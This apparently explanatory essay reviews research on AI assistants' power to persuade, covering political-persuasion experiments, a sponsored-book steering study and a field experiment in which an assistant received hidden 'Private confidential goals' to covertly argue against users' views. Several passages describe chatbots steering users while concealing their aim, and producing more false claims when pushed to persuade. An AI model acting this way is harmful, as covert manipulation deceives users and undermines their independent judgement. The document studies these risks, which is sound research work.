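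Risky conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This supports Barnes's worry that customers' feedback trains assistants to flatter, and weakens the hope that users will leave an assistant that distorts their judgement. In the same feedback data, the share of risky conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, but the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

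More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is weak evidence that the grading is exact, because the scale has only four levels. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human on everything except the severe cases. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Because the researchers could see only single conversations, a user who gradually gave up her own judgement over six months would look like a mild case in each one.

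### Trust in assistants

How much people say they trust AI assistants doesn't match how they use them. In a 2024 poll, only 16% of Americans expected AI to make accurate election information easier to find (Fortune, 2024). A Tulane University student told Fortune that he knew nobody on campus who asked chatbots about candidates, and that you could bully a chatbot into giving the answer you wanted. Two years later, enough voters were consulting chatbots about their ballots that the Inquirer suggested that year's US elections might be the first in which it mattered.

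People can distrust AI as a whole and still trust the assistant they use. Velez and colleagues found some evidence of this. Over the four weeks before the eight weeks of steering began, their participants' average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, outstripping their trust in AI in general. The assistant was not neutral for all of them during this period, because in the third week the researchers had it present a rosier view of social media to a randomly chosen group. The rise is also small, the participants were paid to use the assistant, and the final score is not far above the midpoint. This is much less trust than in Barnes's extreme case, where people trust an AI above every other source, but the participants had used the assistant for only four weeks.

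Dependence worries people at least as much as error does. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 56% feared cognitive dependency on AI, second only to the 64% who feared job losses. In a survey of 48 people in April 2025, Xu and colleagues found that 31 considered advertisements inside AI answers unacceptable and two considered them acceptable. One participant said that because people trust AI, they often fail to notice hidden advertisements and make biased choices without knowing it. The sample is too small for the proportions to mean much, but the remark describes the mechanism that supporters of the strong form have in mind.

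These figures don't show whether the tenant believes her assistant over her newspaper, a search engine or her sister when they disagree, and the argument depends on that comparison. A score of 3.42 would be ample for someone controlling the assistant if she gave the newspaper 2.5, but of little use if she gave her sister 4.5. In Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, political scientists studying how chatbots answer voters thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, but Adam Berinsky, one of the project's leaders, warned voters against treating AI as a neutral source.

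### Influence that leaves no record

A usage log covers only the conversation itself. It may contain a user's question about a rent cap and the assistant's reply, but it doesn't record how she voted, and it cannot show how she would have voted after a different reply. Counts of conversations by subject also don't show what the replies left out.

Free Systems made one causal comparison, between eight states with enough data that held primaries in May 2026 and 22 others that held theirs later. The primaries raised politics' share of Claude conversations by about 20% in the first group, while the share barely changed in the second. The comparison was careful, but it shows only that elections lead people to talk to Claude about politics, not whether Claude's answers affect elections.

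A voter can tell a pollster that she asked an assistant for help, and perhaps that the answer persuaded her, but she can't report a slant she didn't notice. Surveys would therefore miss a successful covert effort to slant an assistant's answers, because users wouldn't have noticed any of the slant.

Developers hold the largest sets of conversations and decide which categories to count and publish, even though their own influence is in question. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside research groups write their own questions about Claude conversations. This helps, but Claude still reads the conversations. A developer could learn much more by giving slanted answers to a random half of its users and comparing how the two halves vote, but it would then be exerting the influence people fear.

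## Experiments with assigned conversations: political opinions and purchases

Researchers have run smaller versions of that test on paid volunteers. They ask people how much they agree with a statement, randomly assign some to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for it and the rest to an unrelated task, and then ask the question again. Because the assignment is random, any sizeable difference between the two groups afterwards should come from the persuasion.

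In Zaller's terms, everyone assigned to the chatbot receives the message, so the results measure only how readily people accept it. If only one tenant in a hundred would start such a conversation at home, a ten-point effect would shrink to a tenth of a point across the city. The chatbot is also unfamiliar to the participants, so it resembles one run by the landlords' association more than it resembles the tenant's own assistant.

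### How far one conversation moves political opinions

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then matched each with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (2025).

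The team found larger effects around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved people who supported the other side by up to ten points, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The largest shift came in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People who knew less about politics also moved more. Both results make sense if few voters have settled views on psychedelics and a ballot measure gives them no party label to guide them. The tenant's rent cap is a similar question.

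Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots directly with a campaign advertisement, testing seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In August 2025, a conversation raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video advertisement. When the chatbots argued against a $15 minimum wage, they shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the advertisement. The 5.9-point result deserves less weight, because a fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video and the researchers had to adapt a result from an earlier experiment.

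These numbers look much bigger than Lin's partly because a participant who moves from neutral to mild agreement counts as a convert here, while the same move would change an average on a 100-point scale only modestly.

In November, the researchers tried newer models and always had them argue against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over about 19% of participants, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 about 15%, and Grok 4 about 12%. The models had the same instructions, so some companies' assistants may be able to influence their users more effectively than others, even if every company tries equally hard.

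### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out what made it more persuasive. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

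| Change | Extra persuasion (points on a 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size, in place of an older one | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, in place of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
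| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o is the best evidence here for the developer's power. OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage, and this made a bigger difference than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. But others can use such methods too. Picking the best of a dozen drafts made an open model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign state could do the same without controlling anybody's assistant.

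The small gain from personal information weakens the argument that assistants will be persuasive because they know their users well. The gain never exceeded one point with any method tested. The models had only a participant's starting opinion, her reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as her age and party. An assistant that has worked for the tenant for years knows far more. Still, if knowing why someone holds an opinion adds less than half a point, the claim that knowledge of users is a major source of influence needs better evidence.

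Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values were less persuasive than the instruction to provide information, and some were less persuasive than giving no strategy. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

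The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it produced more falsehoods but persuaded people no better. Rand, who worked on both this experiment and Lin's, told Scientific American that a chatbot starts making up claims when it runs out of accurate evidence. If so, a company that trained its assistant to be as persuasive as possible would also make it less reliable, and risk the trust that made it useful for persuasion.

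In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, however, the same instruction to use information made no difference overall. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 to 11 points. GPT-5 was most persuasive when it chose its own approach, and it then often urged people to act, for example by calling their state representative. Conversations with more of this urging changed opinions more, while citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the urging may have come after a participant had already begun to agree.

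Studies also disagree about whether conversation makes a message more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message nor conversing with people was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model. By those figures, the text alone had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. A leaflet could therefore have much of a chatbot's effect if people read it as carefully as participants in an experiment do.

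### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

An assistant might be persuasive but no more so than the people a campaign can hire. The main test of this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), another study led by Hackenburg. Participants discussed a policy by text with either an AI or a human and weren't told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

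| Human persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their gain was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

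The AI's main advantage was volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The tenant's assistant already answers her at full length and speed, so it has this advantage without any special training. Any campaign's chatbot has the same advantage if she agrees to talk to it.

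The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied. Users are therefore a weaker check on a company that makes its assistant more persuasive but less accurate, at least for claims they never test.

A further experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, to a canvasser from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity, or to an AI about something else. The canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and Claude by 21. Participants were giving away real money, but at most £1, which they had just received.

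The researchers conclude that even if both sides in a contest can use the best AI, its suppliers could still tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This is close to the claim about control. So far, suppliers seem to have set few such limits. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, the models almost always argued as instructed, and the only recorded exception was a conversation in which Claude presented both sides instead. A developer whose models began refusing to argue for one side would gain influence over external messaging as well as over its own assistant, though the success with small open models limits how much.

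The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not outperform persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The tenant's sister, for example, might persuade the tenant more effectively than a world champion debater would.

### How much of the effect lasts

In two sets of experiments, most of the change wore off within about a month. Participants in the *Science* experiments, who had talked to GPT-4o, retained 36% to 42% of the original shift, and Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third remained in Lin's experiments. More of the change lasted in an earlier study of immigration by Chen and colleagues, where 57% of the shift in participants' average answer to three policy questions remained after five weeks.

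Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer before questioning their 2026 participants again. In September, five to ten months after the conversations, they questioned 2,782 of them. Among these people, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither showed a lasting effect on donations.

A campaign that can hold only one conversation with each voter would therefore do best to hold it shortly before the vote. The company behind an assistant can return to a subject every week. Repetition might let small lasting effects accumulate, or each conversation might only restore what had faded since the last. If one conversation left a lasting change of two points, ten would leave twenty in the first case and about two in the second. These experiments can't distinguish the two cases because they measured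 the effect of a single conversation rather than an ongoing relationship with an assistant.

### The cost of getting a voter to talk

In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as campaign videos. Either could leave support for in-state tuition five percentage points higher about a month later. The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot and compared the cost with that of unskippable YouTube advertisements.

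| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific, a site for paid surveys | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

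The estimated cost per persuaded voter is $48 to $74 for the chatbot and $100 for the video advertisement, but the assumptions heavily favour the chatbot. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would survive outside an experiment. They used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisement and assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. If both kept 14%, the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot $340 to $530. The chatbot's effect may shrink less than the video's, since people who answer an advertisement have chosen to talk. But its effect still needs some discount, because the researchers noticed that the people they recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than those on Prolific. The original comparison is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the chatbot's cost advantage.

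Reaching enough people was the bigger obstacle. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement when the researchers offered $1, only 73, or about one in 113, said at least two things to the chatbot. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, and trying to persuade all of them would yield 5,500 votes at the assumed success rate. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million people, about half the country's adults, would yield about 57,000 votes. The researchers suspect that this estimate is too high because people respond better to a university than to other senders. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million viewers and yield 21,000 votes, even under the pessimistic assumption about its effect.

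Newer models would lower these costs somewhat. On immigration, chatbots in the 2026 experiments were about one and a half times as persuasive as an advertisement, which would cut their cost per voter by a third if the lasting effect grew in proportion. The other 112 people who see the advertisement would still never start a conversation.

The company behind a popular assistant would pay much less per persuaded voter because it already has users. Running the model cost the researchers about five cents per conversation, and nearly all their other spending went on finding people. At the same assumed rate of one convert in twenty conversations, the company would pay about a dollar per persuaded voter. This is the strongest support the political experiments give to the claim about control, and it depends on the company not having to pay to reach people rather than on any special power to persuade.

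The dollar figure is valid only if users would sit through several minutes of argument from an assistant they had opened for another reason. Most questions about elections are requests for facts, so a company whose assistant replied with a campaign speech would be easy to catch. The figure also doesn't account for the customers the company would lose.

### Steering people towards sponsored books

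Shopping experiments come closer to the tenant's position, because participants want help with a task of their own. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and told them they would receive it. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

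One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. In the placement group, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it was told to steer people to the sponsored book. The book was openly labelled as sponsored in one of these groups, the chatbot had no further instruction in another, and in the last it was also told to hide the steering.

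| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Fall in people keeping their book after the debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about 5 |
| Chatbot persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 |
| Chatbot persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about 5 |

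Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The search page and the neutral chatbot didn't differ reliably in how often people picked sponsored books, so people didn't follow the chatbot simply because it was a chatbot. The increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, which worked about equally well with all five models. An operator can put such an instruction in a system prompt.

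The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, as most people did. Only 22.3% of the persuasion group reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when the chatbot concealed its aim. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

The chatbot led people to choose the sponsored book 41 percentage points more often than random choice would when it didn't have to hide its purpose, and 21 points more often when it did. When hiding its purpose, it wrote less about the sponsored book, tailored its praise less to the reader and gave less cursory descriptions of the alternatives. A controller who is afraid of being caught may therefore have only about half the influence. That is still much more than placing the book at the top of the search results achieved.

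The tactics resemble the filtering that supporters of the strong form worry about. Chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but their treatment of the other books best predicted whether people chose a sponsored one. They added caveats to the rival books or gave them only a flat line or two. Outright fabrication was rare. People also chose the sponsored book more often when the chatbot tied it more closely to their tastes, which suggests that personal information may help more in shopping than it did in politics. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the links may not be causal.

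After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. Another possible explanation is that participants lost very little by being steered. In the chat groups, the sponsored book was one of the five best matches for the reader's request. Most participants also preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, which suggests that they didn't much mind which book they got. People are probably harder to steer when they care about the result, as the tenant would about a lease.

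The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five points in all three persuasion groups. Only about a third had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The fall among users of the search page was too small to distinguish from chance. People seem to resent steering more from a chatbot than from a ranked list, so a company caught doing it would lose some sales.

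### Labels and warnings

In the book experiment, more than half of the labelled group chose a sponsored book, even though they had been warned that the chatbot would promote some products and each of those products was marked "Sponsored". This suggests that a law requiring companies to disclose steering would not be enough for people to protect themselves from it.

The label may still have had some effect. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant, but the margins of error allow for anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is less reliable than if they had randomly assigned people to the two groups. Even so, the label didn't bring the figure anywhere near the neutral chatbot's 26.8%.

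The labelling also failed to make people see the chatbot's arguments as promotion. When asked about bias afterwards, many people in the labelled group identified none, although they had seen the labels throughout. A full explanation at the end made them less keen on their books, by as much as it did people who had seen no label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed a book's status but didn't connect it to what the chatbot said about the book. A label on an ordinary advertisement covers the whole message, but here the chatbot also steered people by giving lukewarm descriptions of books that had no label.

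Political experiments had similar results. Chen and colleagues had one chatbot present itself as human and another say it was an AI, and found no difference in how persuasive they were, either immediately or five weeks later. Lin's participants knew that the chatbot was meant to change their minds, and those who opposed the candidate it promoted shifted more than those who already agreed with it, perhaps because they had more room to shift.

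Trump supporters moved towards Harris even when a chatbot argued openly for her. This also counts against one reason for expecting assistants to be unusually powerful. Zaller's account implies that a hidden slant should avoid the resistance that people show to an opponent's leaflet. But if people resist an open opponent so little in conversation, hiding the slant may gain a controller less than the theory suggests. People might resist more if they learned that a particular company or party had paid for the argument.

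### From an assigned chatbot to a person's own assistant

A trusted assistant could be more persuasive than any of these chatbots. Participants had no history with the chatbot they met, and none of these experiments measured how much a record of useful help, such as finding a dentist or correcting a tax return, would add. But the median conversation in Hackenburg's 2026 policy experiments lasted fourteen minutes, and the tenant's assistant can't discuss rent caps for that long every time she asks for a recipe if it is to remain useful to her. Most of its chances to influence her would come as a sentence or two in an answer about something else. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues tests that difference directly, because it included both an overtly persuasive conversation and covert steering.

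The experiments also excluded opposing messages. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside experiments, many conflicting messages compete for people's attention, and people can avoid or ignore sources they dislike. The book experiment was the most restrictive. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online, so the chatbot supplied nearly everything they learned about their options. In the model of filtering, pass-through was close to zero. The 61% figure therefore shows what a controller can achieve when the user agrees not to check. A shopper who spends two minutes reading reviews might be much harder to steer, unless the same assistant summarises the reviews for her.

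None of the experiments measured values, either. The *Science* experiments covered 707 issues, so the effect is unlikely to depend on a few convenient topics, but each participant was measured on an issue that the chatbot had just discussed. To study values, researchers could have a chatbot argue about landlords' rights and then ask participants about inheritance tax or squatters, which the chatbot had not mentioned.

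## Field and long-term studies of assistants and companions in daily use

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested whether a company could quietly change its users' political opinions through an assistant they used for everyday tasks. The researchers built their own assistant, let people get used to it, and then gave it a hidden instruction.

### The hidden instruction

The team emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them signed up. The assistant had web search, file uploads and a voice mode, like the big commercial products. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to plan trips, check political claims and do other small tasks with the study's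 assistant.

In August they randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. The stealth group (1,422 people) got an assistant with an extra section in its system prompt, headed "Private confidential goals". Under these instructions, the model was to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone with no conditions, whenever a conversation touched on something like jobs, money or taxes. It could add a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and had to say nothing about the subject if no natural opening came up. A second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the remark looked forced.

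The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without the extra section. The remaining 632 people did too, but after eight weeks they also had one conversation with a chatbot designed solely to argue against their view.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be easy to promote. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have backed similar ideas, and it fits into conversations about work. AI companies might also have a motive to promote it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to jobs lost to AI. A test before the launch showed that both models could argue for it effectively. A single conversation with either one moved strangers' views by more than half a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread.

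### How rarely the subject came up

The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's 92,308 conversations over the eight weeks. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group hadn't seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken eleven more weeks.

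The mentions were also short. The average user had about 2.2 conversations that mentioned basic income, and the sentences naming it had a median total of 54 words per conversation. That is roughly 120 words in two months, whereas the openly persuasive chatbot typically used 212 in one sitting. Many mentions weren't arguments, as the researchers counted only 1.2 conversations per user in which the assistant argued its assigned side.

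Arguments for basic income were easier to work into conversations than arguments against it. Users whose assistant supported the policy averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for the other users, and the critical remarks often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. A company might therefore find it easier to promote an idea than to attack it.

Velez and colleagues had trouble reaching people, and they take this as a sign that stealth persuasion is inherently hard to deliver. But two small changes to the assistant's home page and suggested topics almost doubled the share of people reached within three weeks. Whoever runs a real assistant controls both features, so they may be able to overcome the difficulty in the same way.

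### Eight weeks against one conversation

| Change towards the side the AI argued | Stealth persuasion, eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Five-point agreement scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Imagined ballot on $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Margin of error for the ballot (95%) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

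The stealth effect on the index is barely statistically significant, and the effect on the imagined ballot is not significant. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable effect at any point and no clear sign of one building up. This counts against the strong form of the claim, which relies on small pushes accumulating. The researchers compare the size of the effect to that of campaign advertisements on a candidate's popularity, which suggests that controlling the assistant gave them about as much influence as an ordinary advertiser has.

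The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the stealth instruction. Part of the gap comes from people who never received the message, and Zaller's two steps make it possible to work out how large that part is. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its average effect on them was:

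0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

If the effect was small only because the arguments reached just 51% of the group, the people reached would have moved by about 0.36 SD, as they did after the overt conversation. The average for the whole group would then have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, which is five times what the researchers found. So missing some people cut the effect roughly in half, and the message's weaker effect on those it reached cut it by a further factor of about five. Even the upper end of the margin of error for people reached, 0.136 SD, is well below 0.36. The estimate for people reached would be too high if vaguer mentions, which the researchers didn't count as arguments, also moved opinion.

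Timing may partly explain why the stealth remarks had a weaker effect. Participants answered the questions immediately after the overt conversation, but possibly weeks after a stealth remark. About a quarter of those who took the final survey had had a conversation in the previous 24 hours that offered an opening to mention basic income. Among them, the estimated effect on those the message had reached was 0.14 SD, or two-fifths of the overt effect. The comparison is rough because people selected themselves into this group by what they chose to talk about. If it is right, passing remarks have some effect that fades within days, and a controller would do best to save them for the last days before a vote.

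More remarks didn't produce more persuasion. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would offer. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the third with the fewest had 0.78, yet both groups' opinions moved by about the same amount. This range is narrow, so we can't infer much from it about the effect of fifty remarks. Trust also made less difference than supporters of the strong form might expect. People who trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 SD and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

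### When users discussed the chosen subject

A side experiment in the third week had a much larger effect. The researchers gave a random half of the participants an assistant with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other half an assistant that gave a balanced account. They paid everyone to discuss social media with their assistant. Those with the slanted assistant ended up 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than the others, five times the stealth effect on basic income.

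Three weeks later, when the instruction was no longer in place, a difference of 0.101 SD remained. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the instruction ended, it had dropped to 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't preregistered this test, and it compares a slanted assistant with a balanced one rather than with no conversation.

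The side experiment is also a partial test of filtering. The hidden instruction told the model to word its web searches to turn up evidence of benefits, to feature those sources, and not to seek out contrary ones. One of the more lasting changes was in what people thought scientists believe. After eight weeks, users of the slanted assistant were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Selective searching could well produce that result, because someone who sees only favourable studies will misjudge the research, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the searches from that of the arguments.

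The tenant who asks her assistant about a rent cap is more like the participants in this side experiment than those in the stealth group, because she raises the subject herself and the whole reply is about it. A hidden slant would therefore probably affect her more than the main result suggests. However, the side experiment does not account for how rarely people ask such questions when they aren't paid to. Few of the conversations in Anthropic's records concern elections or voting.

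### What users noticed

Stealth persuasion made people view the assistant somewhat less favorably. Compared with the control group, people in the stealth group were 0.13 SD more inclined to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more inclined to call it biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Each of these changes is more than three times the size of the change in opinion, so a company would lose a good deal of loyalty for very little influence. All four changes are only just statistically significant.

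The stealth group trusted the assistant as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages. But the message count is weak evidence that users would have kept using it, because the researchers paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

People rated the overt chatbot 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them, and 1.28 SD more biased, than a chatbot that talked about autumn. Both persuasion and suspicion were about ten times as great as under the stealth instruction, or slightly more. Subtlety made the steering harder to notice, but it doesn't seem to have produced more influence for a given amount of suspicion. Similarly, in the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot that hid its purpose sold far fewer sponsored books.

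Velez and colleagues also used a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer, to compare stealth replies with overtly persuasive replies to the same opening messages. The stealth replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Developers train assistants to score well on programs like this, and overt political argument would tend to lower those scores.

### What a more determined company might do

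The result fits a pattern that several writers had already noticed. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies hasn't carried over to the world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. That observation is stronger evidence about campaigns than about companies that control assistants, because a successful covert slant would leave few visible signs, and the lack of known cases doesn't rule one out. The field experiment is stronger evidence because it had a control group.

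Supporters of the strong form can reply that the experiment tested only one of the controller's powers. Velez and colleagues changed the system prompt, which any operator can do, but a developer can also train the model. In Hackenburg's experiments on political persuasion, a change in later training made a large difference. Velez and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an assistant drawing on biased sources might do better than theirs. A company could also tell its assistant to argue more often or more forcefully, but that would make the steering easier to detect, as happened when xAI's Grok began to raise South African politics in conversations about baseball.

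Participants in the experiment also kept their newspapers, friends and other apps, and the assistant blocked nothing. The small stealth effect therefore covers only the opinions an assistant changes. It does not cover the outside messages an assistant could stop, which mattered more in the model of filtering, and the experiment does not show how much a real assistant could block.

Eight weeks is short compared with the years Barnes had in mind, and participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks before the steering began. The researchers had planned a second follow-up survey a month after the first but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. Other features of the study, above all its topic, made persuasion easier. The researchers would expect even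 smaller effects on an issue that already divides the parties.

A small effect could still matter if it reached enough people. If a quarter of voters used the slanted assistant and it moved one in a hundred of them to the company's side, support for that side would rise by a quarter of a percentage point. That is enough to decide a very close vote, which is a reason for concern about elections, but it is far from enough to decide what a society believes.

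The experiment measured opinions on a single policy, not values. A company that wanted to move its users to the left or right in general could slant replies on many more subjects, including everyday advice. Velez and colleagues point out that this would give outside auditors more chances to catch the slant. But auditors would have to be able to tell a slant from a reasonable default, which is easier in replies about basic income than in advice about a sick parent.

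### Assistants that remember their users

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion to include building relationships and shaping what people want. Longer studies of personalised assistants and companions are relevant to this kind of influence, though most measure feelings towards the AI rather than opinions about the world.

If knowledge of users matters as much as supporters of the strong form think, an assistant that remembers its user should become more influential. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations in one group, a profile drawn from a long questionnaire in a second, and no information about the user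 in a third.

Participants could tell when the chatbot knew about them, but this made little difference to how they felt about it. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and useful, at about the same pace in all three groups. This supports Barnes, who put more weight on the time people spend with a system than on what it knows about them.

The researchers also tested reliance directly by having participants propose unusual uses for a household object on the last day, while an AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People whose chatbot had remembered them accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did, but they accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (0.17 SD), a result the researchers treat as exploratory. If the effect is real, memory might make people readier to accept reasonable suggestions without making them gullible, which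 could still help a careful controller, who would make only reasonable suggestions anyway.

At first, both personalised groups said they were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a new acquaintance who already seems to know them. This can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot with a memory still had nothing to remember after the first session. The researchers note that both personalised chatbots also had extra instructions for tailoring their replies, and these may have put people off.

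Memory seemed to draw out more personal information. The number of things people revealed about themselves rose in every group, but fastest in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants in that group didn't report more intimate conversations than the others, so they may not have noticed that they were telling the chatbot more. Such details are useful to a company that controls an assistant, even if memory doesn't make the assistant more persuasive today.

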